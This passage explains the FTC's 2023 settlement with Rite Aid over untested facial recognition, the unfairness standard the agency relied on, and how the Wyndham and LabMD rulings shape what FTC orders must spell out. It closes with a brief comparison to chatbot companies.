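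The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition without testing its accuracy, keeping out poor-quality photographs, training staff properly or tracking false matches. No federal rule listed the safeguards that such a system needed, so the FTC relied on its general power over unfair practices. That power covers substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test resembles the Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent.

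Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled in December 2023. The order banned the company for five years from using facial recognition for security and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If it used certain other automated biometric systems, it would have to assess the risk to consumers, test the system regularly, tell people about it, investigate their complaints, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya called these terms a strong baseline for other companies.

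The order legally bound only Rite Aid, and no court decided whether the FTC was right about what counts as reasonable safeguards. Courts may still expect companies to learn from such cases. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a hotel group argued that it had no fair notice of what data security the FTC expected. A federal appeals court rejected the argument, partly because the FTC had published guidance and its earlier complaints against other companies.

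In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an FTC order that required a medical laboratory to have a "reasonably designed" security programme, because the laboratory could not tell what would satisfy it. The FTC therefore has to name specific measures if it wants an order to survive a court challenge, which makes its orders more useful to other companies with similar systems. A chatbot company could borrow Rite Aid's duties to test and monitor, but those duties don't cover how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user.
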